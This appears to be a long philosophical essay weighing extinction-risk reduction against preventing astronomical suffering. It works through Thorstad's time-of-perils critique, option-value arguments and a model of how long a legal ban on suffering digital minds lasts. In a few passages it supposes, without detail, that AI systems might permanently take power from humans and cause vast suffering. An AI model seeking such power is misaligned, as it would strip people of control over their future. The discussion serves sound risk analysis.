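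One answer is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds that this lacks detail, and tries to estimate what greater unity could do. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at best twenty times as much reason to reduce extinction risk. But cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% would be a two-thousandfold reduction. The estimate covers only how much a government would care, though, and a world authority might also be able to do things that no single country can, such as inspecting every laboratory.

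A second answer comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic growth model, in which society divides its workers between producing goods and producing safety. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so it becomes rational to move workers into safety. Risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but he points out that the model makes consumption the source of the danger, while most pessimists worry about technologies such as engineered pathogens. Safety research can also create danger, since a machine for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. The result also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, which countries may not do when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people who haven't been born.

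Others hope that settling space will reduce the risk, since a catastrophe on one planet would leave the rest untouched. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters, but Ord puts their risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century. Most of the one-in-six total risk Ord estimates comes from human activity, and anyone able to infect every person on Earth could perhaps also infect a colony on Mars. Colonies many light years apart would be much harder to destroy together, but founding them will take millennia, and the argument depends on the dangerous period being short.

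In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the further possibility that an advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says the questions this raises are too difficult to deal with in one paper. That is reasonable, but the omission is large, because many of the people he is arguing against expect AI to be both the main danger and the way out of it. His doubts about wisdom, economics and space do not address their main reason for believing in a time of perils.

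### Why the risk might fall anyway

Carl Shulman thinks the risk will probably fall close to zero within a few centuries if we survive. *Duration of the time of perils*, a forum entry on the question, quotes his reasons. Wealth and technology would protect us against natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation would protect us against pathogens. If factories could make most things locally, the economy could regrow from whatever survived a disaster. None of this depends on people becoming much wiser, so it answers Thorstad better than the appeal to virtue does. But it assumes that defences will improve faster than weapons, which nobody can show yet.

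Some dangers may also arise only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, distinguishes risks that continue for as long as we are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition. The arrival of superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, we may not have to face that danger again. Assuming a constant rate of risk means treating every danger as the first kind. The critique illustrates the result with the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. That gives roughly a 90% chance of surviving a century, which sounds reasonable, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years.

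A more general objection relies on Tarsney's point that long survival is evidence of a low rate, so a constant 20% is implausible for any civilisation that has already lasted a very long time. One commenter on Thorstad's post compared this to a sports season. If we expect a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, it was probably better than we thought.

Suppose we think the true extinction risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century. We would then put the risk in the first century at about 10%. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 11% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. So anyone alive after ten centuries should be about 90% confident that the lower risk is the true one, and should put the risk in the next century at about 2%. After twenty centuries, their estimate should be about 0.3%.

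Thorstad's four centuries may therefore badly underestimate the length of the future, but it doesn't follow that prevention is worth more. In the example, removing all of this century's risk is worth one century whether the true rate is 20% or 0.1%, so its average value is also one century. Multiplying the average risk by the average value of surviving gives about 50 centuries, but this is a mistake because it combines the danger from one possible world with the long future from the other. Another commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* warned against this kind of mistake. Tarsney's averaging avoids it because he sets the size of the reduction independently of the later rate, which amounts to allowing that the danger before the year 3022 might be quite different from the danger after it.

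So prevention has astronomical value only if the world is dangerous now and safe later. Suppose the risk is 20% for two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth about 16,000 centuries, against a tenth of a century in the Simple Model. Somebody who gives this scenario a 1% chance should still value the cut at about 160 centuries. The scenario adds more value than the Simple Model gives unless its probability is below about 1 in 160,000.

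Thorstad thinks it may fall below that. Under the hypothesis, risk has recently risen and is still rising, but will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like this, and he suggests that without a specific argument we might give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million. He also thinks some forms of it are much more believable than others, and that a risk that falls and then flares up from time to time is more believable than one that never returns. Even occasional flare-ups would greatly reduce the value of the future. If there were no risk for nine centuries out of ten and a 20% risk in the tenth, the future after the time of perils would be worth only 49 centuries.

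One reader replied that any account of the risk looks odd if we accept that it is high today. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. If it has now jumped to one in five, it will either stay there or fall again, and it isn't obvious why staying should be thousands of times more likely. Others answered that if big changes are rare, we should expect the new level to last, and that guessing about trajectories isn't much use without looking closely at the technologies involved. The critique of Thorstad suggests a 5 to 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgment.

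Putting the odds of lasting safety at one in a million seems far too confident, since the danger could end in several distinct ways, and Thorstad's paper sets aside the most discussed of them. But even a 1% chance would cut the value of prevention to about a hundredth of what it would be if lasting safety were certain, and simple estimates of how many future lives a precaution saves rarely include that discount.

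### How long a precaution has to last

The Simple Model assumes that a precaution works for exactly one century. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán counts in years and lets the duration of the risk reduction vary. A law restricting computing power for AI might last five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might last thousands.

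In his worked example, the annual risk of extinction is 0.2229% for the next hundred years, a one-in-five chance in total, and 0.01% after that. He counts only the first 10,000 years. Without any precaution, the expected future is about 5,117 years long. Halving the risk for only the next five years adds 28.6 years.

The report also gives results for a much smaller precaution, which removes a ten-thousandth of whatever risk there is. The table converts some of these results into days, where one day is the value of the whole world for a day at its present level. The conversion assumes that this level stays constant.

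| How long the reduction lasts | Risk stays constant | Risk is high, then falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 50 years | 1.7 | 32 |
| 500 years | 11 | 76 |
| 2,000 years | 16 | 114 |

Extending a precaution from one year to fifty multiplies its value about fifty times in either column, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 increases its value by only about half. After 500 years, there will probably be nobody left to protect if the risk stays constant, and there is little risk left to remove if it falls.

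Muñoz Morán guesses, without data, that reductions in risk are unlikely to last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because somebody else would probably have taken a similar step later. His results also depend heavily on his other inputs. If value grows with the cube of time instead of staying constant, his figure for a five-year reduction with falling risk becomes about six million times larger. He also assumes a later risk of 0.01% a year. If that risk continued, civilisation would have almost no chance of lasting another million years, so anyone who expects lasting safety will think his results are too low.

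Still, in his worked example the benefit lasts much longer than the precaution. The gain comes to about six days during the five years when the precaution is working, and practically all of the 28.6 years arrive after it has ended. The government could repeal the law in year six, and its successors could forget why anybody passed it, but the people it had saved would still be alive. The gain does depend on those people and their descendants avoiding later catastrophes.

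As in Tarsney's example, people can change their beliefs and governments without losing the gain. Some routes to safety, such as a permanent ban on certain weapons, do require an institution to last, but a later society could replace the ban with something that worked as well. So preventing extinction has astronomical benefits only if safety lasts, but no particular values have to last with it.

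## Surviving into a world that cannot correct itself

Preventing extinction doesn't require any particular values to last, but it doesn't produce good values either. The people saved from a pandemic might have descendants who run the miserable digital economy that DiGiovanni describes. A common reply is that our uncertainty about how the future will turn out is a reason to survive. Later generations will know more than we do, so we should make sure they exist and let them decide whether humanity ought to carry on. They could still choose to stop, but nobody could reverse an extinction that had already happened.

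This is the option-value argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version of it in 2013, arguing that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, our best plan is to make sure that a future humanity exists with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely. MacAskill wrote a year later that a surviving humanity always has the option of letting itself die out or, more realistically, of shrinking its population. Rozendal (2019) disputes both arguments in a philosophy master's thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*. An excerpt from it, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, contains the shortest version of the objection.

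### Why the option looks valuable

Suppose a family has moved away and isn't sure whether it will ever want to go back. The family may sensibly keep the old house, because it can sell the house next year but probably couldn't buy it back. That reasoning depends on still owning the house next year, so the family gains nothing by waiting if the bank is about to take it.

Rozendal treats civilisation as an asset of this kind. We are very unsure whether humanity's long future will be good, and extinction is irreversible. Rozendal allows that another civilisation might eventually arise on Earth, but that would not be a choice anyone had made based on better information.

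There are also good reasons to expect later people to choose better than we would. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that many of our ancestors' moral views disgust us, and that our descendants may well be disgusted by some of ours, however obviously right they seem to us. Later people should also know more about the universe and be better at forecasting. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are thinking of the choice whether to settle space, because nearly everyone who might ever live would live there. If our descendants found that settlement would spread more misery than happiness, they could stay on Earth.

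### The futures with no way to stop

To stay at home, people would need good information, but they would also have to care about the right things, put morality ahead of large profits, and coordinate so well that no group launched a ship. Brauner and Grosse-Holz stress that moderate progress on each of these achieves nothing, because a civilisation that is nearly coordinated enough still leaves.

In one bad future, a few firms run the economy on digital workers who suffer, and the firms' owners get rich from it. The workers can't end the system, and the owners, who could, don't want to. Some citizens are horrified, but any country that shut its workers down would fall behind the countries that didn't. The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that people in worlds like this will probably lack the motive or the coordination to end them, since people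 who had both would be unlikely to end up there.

Rozendal reaches the same conclusion by sorting futures according to whether humanity can change course and whether it wants to. The option exists only in futures where humanity both can and wants to change course, which is where it is least likely to be needed. Lukas Gloor, a researcher whom the forum post quotes at length, similarly criticizes people who want to save humanity now and leave the problem of suffering to its descendants. He argues that they are relying on careful altruists being in charge later, when the most worrying futures are those in which careful altruists are not in charge. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible while nobody compassionate is in control.

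### How much option value is left

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers in a footnote. They suppose an even chance that, after long reflection, we would conclude that preventing suffering and other evils matters far more than creating good things, and an even chance that we would give weight to both. Separately, they suppose an even chance that indifferent actors will control the future and an even chance that good ones will, where "good" means wanting exactly what we would want after that reflection. The table gives the value of settling space in each case, with an empty universe counted as zero.

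| What reflection would show | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing evils matters far more | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can choose to stay at home |
| Creating good things matters too | −5 | 100 |

Each of the four cases has a probability of one in four. If nobody can stop, the average is −3.75. If good actors can stay at home when settlement would do harm, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, so the option to stop is worth 2.5. If indifferent actors would also stop whenever settlement did harm, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. The option is therefore worth less than a tenth as much when only good actors would use it.

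The option also makes little difference to whether survival is worth having. In this example, survival is better than extinction if the chance of good actors is above 54% without the option, or above 51% with it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also built a fuller model, in which the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence and the option is worth 0.07. If that range describes a bell curve centred on zero, an option that always worked would be worth about 0.22, roughly three times as much. They call the option value "fairly moderate" and acknowledge a lot of uncertainty.

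The −10 in the table means that good actors would do little harm even if they settled space when they shouldn't. If that figure were −60, the option would be worth 15. Harm on that scale is conceivable, because kind people with false beliefs about which minds can suffer could cause suffering across a galaxy. So the strength of the option-value argument depends on how much of the suffering we fear would come from ignorance and how much from indifference. Factory farming suggests indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that most people around the world express concern for farmed animals, though they warn that the data are limited. Yet meat consumption per head has risen for more than fifty years.

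Gloor accepts that option value still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. Even a careful and well-meaning civilisation would have some harm left to prevent, and it might discover something that completely changes its priorities, such as that doing nothing would allow more suffering than acting. But he doesn't think this is enough to make preventing extinction the top priority for someone who thinks there is only a small chance that creating happiness matters a lot.

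A few determined altruists might also be able to end a hopeless civilisation without everyone's agreement. Rozendal mentions this possibility but adds that a small group with that much power could also end a civilisation with an excellent future.

One commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* thought it conceded too much. The commenter argued that futures in which humans stay in control and reflect carefully could still be terrible, because many people believe in harsh retribution or would accept enormous suffering for enormous happiness. On this view, keeping options open works best when you are the person who will choose later. Another reader wanted a different title, because the objection applies only to preventing extinction as a way of keeping options open, and there are other ways. That seems right. The post recommends putting some effort into improving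 the future that humanity would survive into, and doesn't recommend raising the risk of extinction.

### How long the choice stays open

DiGiovanni argues that futures with astronomical suffering, like extinction, tend to be ones in which people with ordinary human values have lost control of events. Option value, the value of preserving later people's ability to choose, therefore gives the same kind of reason to prevent both.

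Humanity might lose control by settling space too early. If groups leave before people have thought carefully about what they want, distance will make it very hard for them to agree later. Two settlements 1,000 light years apart would wait 2,000 years for a reply to a message. AI systems might also take power from humans permanently, whether or not they killed anyone, and then cause astronomical suffering. DiGiovanni says it may be easier to stop such systems from causing that suffering than to make sure they never aim to take power. If so, even the danger from AI gives no clear reason to prioritize preventing extinction.

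Distance complicates the argument for preventing extinction. In Tarsney's cubic model, survival is worth so much because civilisation spreads across the galaxy, but that spread also ends humanity's ability to change course together. Tarsney assumes that settlers leave after a thousand years, so humanity would have roughly that long to decide on its course.

So the option-value argument works only if survivors keep both the power and the will to change course until they have learned enough to use them. If there is a 10% chance each century of losing either for good, and it takes five centuries to find out whether the future is worth having, the chance that they can still act on the answer is 59%. If it takes ten centuries, the chance is 35%. The case for survival needs this assumption only when it appeals to the choices survival leaves open. A civilisation that can no longer correct itself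 still exists, and would count as a success in Tarsney's model.

### Whether survival is good on balance

If option value is small, the case for preventing extinction must rest on a forecast that the future will be good on balance. Mogensen (2023) writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on this. Even people who are sure that survival is good need to know how good it is before they can rank it against other priorities.

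Optimists have tended to be careful about predicting a good future. Derek Parfit, a philosopher who took up the question at the end of his last book, wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Ord describes humanity's potential but says he is not making a prophecy. Some philosophers are openly pessimistic. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life. Todd May takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment animals and will probably continue to.

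Brauner and Grosse-Holz cautiously argue that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. Projecting today's world into space doesn't settle the question for them, because the result in their model is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. With the square root, an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts a thousandth as much as a human instead of a millionth. This extra weight makes the result negative because the model assumes that settlers would take suffering wild animals with them.

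Their better argument is about what powerful people will want. Our descendants may share the values we would hold after careful thought, or they may want things we are indifferent to, but they are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we want. If they share our values, they will put a lot of resources into making the world good. If they don't, they will put most of their resources into things that are neither good nor bad, and very little into producing suffering for its own sake. The average value of possible futures can then be positive even if most of them aren't good, because the good futures contain more value than the bad ones contain suffering.

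People can cause suffering without wanting it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this, giving slavery and factory farming as examples. They reply that even a little concern for digital workers could make a large difference, since a civilisation could probably avoid most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity. They may be right, but they are guessing about minds that nobody has built.

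Critics can accept all these forecasts and still reject the conclusion, because they don't think happiness makes up for suffering one for one. DiGiovanni describes a common view on which each extra miserable life is equally bad however many people already exist, while each extra happy life adds less than the one before. On this view, a larger future looks worse even if the proportion of happy lives stays the same, so the enormous number of future lives that makes extinction seem so important is a reason against survival. DiGiovanni also suggests that an excellent future may need many things to go right at once, while a huge increase in suffering needs far fewer conditions.

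Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer such critics two possible reasons to support work against extinction. First, if another civilisation would settle our part of the universe after we died out, and would do it more cruelly, then our survival could be the lesser evil. The newcomers would have to be worse than us by a factor greater than one divided by the chance that they arrive. If that chance is three in four, they have to be more than a third worse. If it is one in ten, they have to be more than ten times as bad, and nobody has good evidence about how cruel aliens would be. Second, work against extinction also prevents lesser catastrophes, from which a society might recover with worse values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-run benefit of this is half as large as the benefit of avoiding extinction. Still, they concede that targeted work on extinction looks neutral or unexciting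 on the most sceptical moral outlook they can construct, except for work on misaligned AI, which would probably settle space itself.

Work against severe suffering relies much less on this argument, because people who disagree about what makes life good nearly all agree that intense suffering is bad. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that someone torn between moral views may do best to prevent it, even if few of those views make it the top priority. People who agree on this goal can still disagree about how much it matters, and a classical utilitarian who thinks s-risks are very unlikely could put preventing extinction first. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a particular project will help. If campaigners persuade people to care about more kinds of beings, those people might want to create more of them, and some would have miserable lives.

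Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing extinction has the advantage in persistence. They think it is easier to stop an event this century than to predictably influence the world millions of years from now by improving today's values, although they don't know how much easier. But the argument for preventing extinction also depends on an assumption about value, which can weaken it just as much.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the future will be good and a 40% chance that it will be equally bad. The expected value of saving humanity is then a fifth of what it would be if the future were certain to be good. That share rises to 56% if the bad futures are only a tenth as bad as the good ones are good. If they are twice as bad, saving humanity does harm in expectation. By comparison, if they think a safeguard against suffering has a one-in-three chance of lasting, its expected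 value is a third of what it would be if it were certain to last.

### Equipping later generations

DiGiovanni's proposal to put later people in a better position to prevent suffering is the closest that work on s-risks comes to option value. Both leave the decision to people who will know more. But preventing extinction only ensures that somebody will be there to decide, while DiGiovanni also wants to make those people more able and more willing to decide well.

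In the example from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, that means raising the chance that good actors control the future. Each extra percentage point is worth about 1 unit, because it replaces a future worth −52.5 on average with one worth 50. If good actors have a 50% chance of control, reducing the risk of extinction by a percentage point has a slightly negative value. If they have a 60% chance, it is worth 0.09 units. The units are invented, but whenever good futures are better than extinction and bad ones are worse, moving a percentage point of probability from bad futures to good ones does more good than moving it from extinction to survival, though it may also be far harder.

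DiGiovanni suggests some modest steps that people could take today. They could write detailed accounts of what makes s-risks more likely, and build up knowledge of subjects such as game theory, economics and history that help to predict how powerful people will behave. They could also promote norms of cooperation, so that people working to prevent s-risks don't waste effort fighting those with other goals. Political reform might also help, because in a system where parties compromise, even a small minority that cares about powerless beings can win them some protection.

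Later people might do all of this themselves, with better information, but DiGiovanni answers that they will have less time to prepare. If they have ten years' warning of a danger and the research takes forty, early work is valuable however clever they are. If the warning is long enough, early work saves them some effort and changes little else.

For the work to succeed, civilisation has to survive, somebody has to go on studying what we leave, and the world has to be still open to influence when the danger comes, which it wouldn't be if a permanent regime had already taken over. If the danger is a single decision, such as whether to let the first settlers leave, these conditions need to hold only until people have made it. If there is a 10% chance per century of losing them, there is a 90% chance that they last until a decision one century away, and a 35% chance that they last until one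 ten centuries away. If the danger never goes away, as in an economy that could return to using miserable workers at any time, the conditions have to hold for as long as the economy exists.

Knowledge is probably easier to pass on than concern. Medieval scholars revived Roman law from old manuscripts about six centuries after the western empire fell, so knowledge can survive long periods when hardly anyone uses it. But a generation might understand exactly how its economy causes suffering and not care. It would then be able to stop but wouldn't want to, and Rozendal finds no option value in that case. The people DiGiovanni hopes to equip would also need to inherit a norm against causing immense suffering, which a society can abandon even if it keeps the knowledge.

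## A safeguard against suffering that later generations can drop

Campaigners might try to protect the norm against causing immense suffering by getting it written into law. Suppose they persuade the world's governments to ban creating digital minds that suffer on a vast scale. The ban stops firms that would otherwise have run the economy on such minds, but any later government that wants the profits can repeal it.

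Societies have reversed legal safeguards against suffering before. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. The first abolition gave people enslaved in Guadeloupe about eight years of freedom, but it did little for later generations if the second abolition would have happened anyway.

Tarsney chose extinction as his worked example mainly because it is easy to quantify. He notes that his model could also describe attempts to improve political institutions or moral values. One aim he mentions, getting people to recognise the moral status of some class of beings, is close to what the ban's campaigners want. He splits the question of how long such a gain lasts into "persistence", which a later repeal would end, and "complement persistence", which fails if the ban would have passed anyway.

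### Three states of the world

Tarsney doesn't work out the case of a law or a norm. The model below covers that case about as simply as possible. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its rates.

At any time, civilisation has the safeguard, lacks it and contains suffering on an astronomical scale, or is extinct. A civilisation with the safeguard loses it at the lapse rate, a, and one without it acquires it at the catch-up rate, b. Both go extinct at the extinction rate, h, and extinction is permanent.

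Suppose two copies of the world differ only in whether the ban is in force today. Their prospects become the same if a catastrophe ends civilisation in both, if the copy with the ban repeals it, or if the copy without the ban passes one. Any of these events can come first, so we add their rates, and the difference made by today's campaign fades at the rate h + a + b.

The algebra gives the same result. Let x be the probability that the safeguard is in force at time t if the world starts with it, and y the probability if the world starts without it. Let S be the probability that civilisation still exists, which is e^(−ht) in both cases. A world can only acquire the safeguard if it exists and lacks it, which has probability S − x or S − y, so:

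dx/dt = b(S − x) − (h + a)x

dy/dt = b(S − y) − (h + a)y

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes S:

d(x − y)/dt = −(h + a + b)(x − y)

The difference x − y starts at 1, so at time t it is e^(−(h + a + b)t). Adding this up over the whole future gives 1/(h + a + b) extra centuries with the safeguard. Civilisation is equally likely to exist in both cases, so a successful campaign averts the same number of centuries of astronomical suffering.

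For an averted extinction, only h appears. The difference between a living world and an empty one fades at the rate h, so the gain is 1/h centuries of existence. Dividing one by the other shows how much longer the gain against extinction lasts:

(1/h) ÷ (1/(h + a + b)) = 1 + (a + b)/h

The claim that extinction work has an advantage in permanence means that this ratio is large. The ratio depends on how a + b compares with h, so we learn little about it from knowing that a law will probably lapse one day unless we also know how soon civilisation is likely to end.

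### Putting in numbers

Suppose that the lapse rate and the catch-up rate are both 1% per century and that the extinction rate is 0.1%. The difference the ban makes then fades at 2.1% per century, to 81% after ten centuries and 12% after a hundred. In total, the ban averts about 48 centuries of suffering. Averting an extinction still has 90% of its effect after a hundred centuries, and in total it adds 1,000 centuries of existence, 21 times as many.

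If the extinction rate is 10% instead, the ban averts 8.3 centuries of suffering, and averting an extinction adds ten centuries of existence, only 1.2 times as long. The two gains now usually end together, because civilisation ends before anyone repeals the ban.

| Extinction rate per century | Suffering averted by the ban (centuries) | Existence gained by averting extinction (centuries) | Ratio | Ratio if civilisation spreads |
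|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48 | 1,000 | 21 | about 190,000 |
| 1% | 33 | 100 | 3 | 81 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 10 | 1.2 | about 2 |

The last column raises the ratio to the fourth power, as in Tarsney's cubic-growth model, where a gain that lasts longer also affects a civilisation spread across many more stars. For someone who expects a safe civilisation to fill the galaxy, a 1% chance of repeal per century and a 1% chance of catching up together make the ban almost 200,000 times less valuable than one as durable as survival.

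Not all pessimists about extinction belong in the bottom row, because the relevant extinction rate is the one over the period when the ban would be preventing suffering. Someone who believes in the time of perils should mostly use the low rate expected afterwards, since the dangerous years reduce the chance of getting either gain by the same proportion. Only people who expect the danger to continue, as in Thorstad's Simple Model, can say that the durability of laws hardly matters.

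Uncertainty about the extinction rate doesn't make the two equal either. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% per century, averting extinction adds 505 centuries on average and the ban averts 28 centuries of suffering, a ratio of 18. Most of each average comes from the 0.1% case.

These ratios compare only how long the two gains last. Preventing a century of astronomical suffering could be worth far more than securing a century of ordinary existence, and it may be much easier to make a ban more likely than to make extinction less likely. With a ratio of 21, the ban still does as much good as averting extinction if it is 21 times as valuable for each century that it lasts, or if the same money changes its probability by 21 times as much.

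### Why it isn't enough to stop the repeal

The catch-up rate enters the formula in the same way as the lapse rate, which limits what campaigners gain by making a ban permanent. Suppose they write the ban into a constitution that nobody can ever amend, so that a is zero. With b at 1% and h at 0.1%, the ban now averts 91 centuries of suffering instead of 48. The campaign's value only about doubles, because there was always a fair chance that somebody else would have passed the same law later.

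Either rate alone could produce the same total. If a is 2% and b is zero, every surviving world eventually becomes cruel, and the campaign delays this by about 50 centuries. If a is zero and b is 2%, every surviving world eventually becomes decent, and the campaign makes this happen about 50 centuries sooner. The campaign makes the same difference in both cases, even though the second future is far better than the first.

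Tarsney describes a sceptic who argues that any improvement we make to institutions or values will almost certainly be undone, or else was very likely to happen without us. A defence of early work has to answer both objections, and evidence for one can be evidence against the other. If cruelty is very profitable, for example, a ban on it is hard to keep, but nobody is likely to pass one later by accident.

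Replacement affects the value of averting extinction in the same way that the catch-up rate affects the value of the ban. If another civilisation replaces ours at a rate c, averting extinction is worth 1/(h + c) centuries rather than 1/h. The ban's value doesn't change, because its effect ends no later than our civilisation does, and the newcomers will pass or reject such laws for their own reasons. The ratio becomes (h + a + b)/(h + c).

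Replacement matters little at the extinction rates used so far. At the highest replacement rate Tarsney thinks plausible, one in a million per year (0.01% per century), the ratio falls from 21 to 19. But if the extinction rate is only 0.001% per century, the same replacement rate lowers the ratio from about 2,000 to about 180.

### How long laws actually last

A lapse rate of 1% per century is optimistic, because it implies that a law lasts 10,000 years on average, about twice as long as writing has existed. Forethought suggests that the founders of the United States may have caused some of their values to persist for an extremely long time, since the Constitution has helped liberal values survive, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years. That is a long time for a constitution, but it is very little evidence about the next 10,000 years. Tarsney mentions long-lived religions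 as evidence that the right combination of ideas, traditions and institutions can make values persist. But people remember the religions that lasted better than the ones that vanished, so the sample is biased towards persistence.

There is some direct evidence about how long ordinary laws last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected the histories of more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900, according to the abstract of his paper reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He compared the policies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Which side wins a very close vote is partly luck, so the two groups should be otherwise similar, and later differences between them are probably due to the result. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage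 points.

This is almost exactly x − y in the three-state model, since no American state has gone extinct. If 40% of the difference remains after a century and it fades at a constant rate, then a + b is about 92% per century, 46 times the combined rate in the worked example. A ban with that rate would avert only about 1.1 centuries of suffering when the extinction rate is 0.1%, and the gain from preventing extinction would last about 920 times as long. Even with an extinction rate of 10%, it would last ten times as long.

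Freitas-Groff's result could support a more optimistic reading, though. He found an effect of over 40 points at all three dates, whereas a constant rate of decay that cut the difference to 40% within 20 years would cut it to 1% within a hundred. If the effect stayed near 40 points throughout, some policies must have lost their influence quickly while others hardly faded. But the abstract gives only that minimum for each date, so we can't tell from it how much the effect shrank between them.

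It also isn't clear that a ban on suffering workers would behave like an average state policy. Many laws may survive because nobody cares enough to repeal them, but powerful firms would try in every generation to repeal a law that cost them a lot of money. On the other hand, we should expect the result to matter most when a vote is close, because the public is evenly divided. A ban that most people already supported would be more likely to pass eventually even if it lost the first vote, so the catch-up rate would be higher and the gain from winning early would be smaller.

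The reasons laws and values have changed so often may not always apply. Forethought points out that rulers die, can't precisely choose the next generation's values, and can't leave institutions that will reliably pursue their goals. These limits keep a and b high, but advanced technology might remove them. That would change the comparison a lot, but it wouldn't necessarily favour kind laws over cruel ones.

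### The assumptions behind the result

The model assumes that the rates never change, that everybody knows them, and that extinction is equally likely with or without the ban. It also assumes that suffering begins as soon as the safeguard is absent, and that a world that has repealed the ban is no more likely to restore it than a world that never had it is to adopt it. Finally, it assumes that the world's moral condition has only two possible states. Some of these assumptions hardly matter, but others could reverse the conclusion.

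Uncertainty about the rates greatly raises the ban's expected value. Suppose that a + b is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per century, with h at 0.1%. The ban averts about ten centuries of suffering at the higher rate and 500 at the lower, an average of 255. An averted extinction is worth about four times as much. If we had averaged the two rates before applying the formula, the averted extinction would have seemed worth about 51 times as much as the ban. The same effect helped the pandemic research in Tarsney's calculation. Most of a safeguard's expected value can come from a small chance that it will be extremely durable, so the ban's expected value depends less on how long laws typically last than on whether a few of them last almost forever.

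The digital economy that the ban is meant to regulate does not exist yet, and the ban has to survive until it does before it can prevent any suffering. If that economy arrives in ten centuries, a campaign today averts 39 centuries of suffering instead of 48. At the rate inferred from the American referendums, a delay of just two centuries would leave about 16% of the original benefit, or roughly 17 years of averted suffering. Preventing an extinction does good without this wait, because the people it saves go on living.

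A repealed ban probably leaves some trace. People who remember it may restore it sooner than people who never had one would introduce it, so part of its effect would outlast the repeal. Repeals that a later government quickly reverses should hardly count towards the lapse rate. But a bad experience with the ban could make people less willing to try again.

The risk of extinction may also depend on whether a civilisation has the ban. If the extinction rate is 0.2% per century for a cruel civilisation and 0.1% for one with the ban, the ban averts about 31 centuries of suffering instead of 48, because the cruel civilisation would tend to end sooner. But the ban also adds about 31 centuries to civilisation's expected life. Campaigners who think decent societies are safer can therefore count longer survival as a benefit of the ban, while those who expect rivals to defeat a society that gives up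 cheap labour have to count that risk against it.

Campaigners could also try to lower the lapse rate rather than change the current law. In the worked example, a world that starts with the ban can still expect 476 centuries of astronomical suffering, because it will lose the ban many times before the world ends. Halving the lapse rate forever, from 1% to 0.5%, would avert about 164 of those centuries, more than three times as many as passing the ban would. If the stronger protection lasted only one century, it would avert about a quarter of a century of suffering. But later generations can also drop whatever makes the ban harder to repeal, such as a special court or a strong tradition.

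According to Tarsney, a durable constitution has to be strong enough to resist bad people who hold power for a while, and flexible enough to adapt when circumstances change. He thinks it more likely that such arrangements exist and we don't know how to find them than that they are impossible. So the lapse rate depends partly on our ignorance, and research could reduce it. The longer we want an improvement to last, the harder it is to identify the steps that would make it last.

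The two-position switch is the most questionable assumption. In a footnote, Tarsney instead imagines the quality of a society's moral values as a position on a scale, which moves up or down one step with equal probability in each period. If an early campaign raises the society from +2 to +3, it may later fall to +2 or lower, but its expected position is one step higher at every future date because nothing pulls it back to where it would have been. If each step is worth the same amount, the benefit lasts as long as civilisation does, which is 1/h centuries, and the ratio between the two gains falls to one.

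The three-state model gives a different answer because its rates always return the world towards the same long-run mixture of good and bad centuries. It is an open question which picture better describes history. The effect of an early step would also fade on a scale with a top and a bottom, since a society's starting point matters less and less as it keeps reaching the limits. And s-risks may not depend smoothly on moral quality. If astronomical suffering occurs only when concern for powerless minds falls below some threshold, the early step matters only by changing the chance of being below it. For a society that starts near the threshold and moves one step per century, an extra step lowers that chance by roughly 4 percentage points after a hundred centuries and by 0.4 after ten thousand, if the society survives that long, which is a much slower decline than an exponential one.

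Settling space lowers the extinction rate, because a catastrophe in one place no longer kills everyone, so the gain from survival lasts longer. It doesn't do the same for the ban if each settlement inherits its laws from its founders and then faces the same lapse and catch-up rates as a single world would. A repeal in one settlement wouldn't affect the others, but the chance that any given settlement has the ban at a given date would be the same as before. More settlements make the average outcome more predictable without improving it. Since the gain from survival lasts longer and the ban's lapse and catch-up rates don't change, the ratio rises.

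### A civilisation that lasts without staying good

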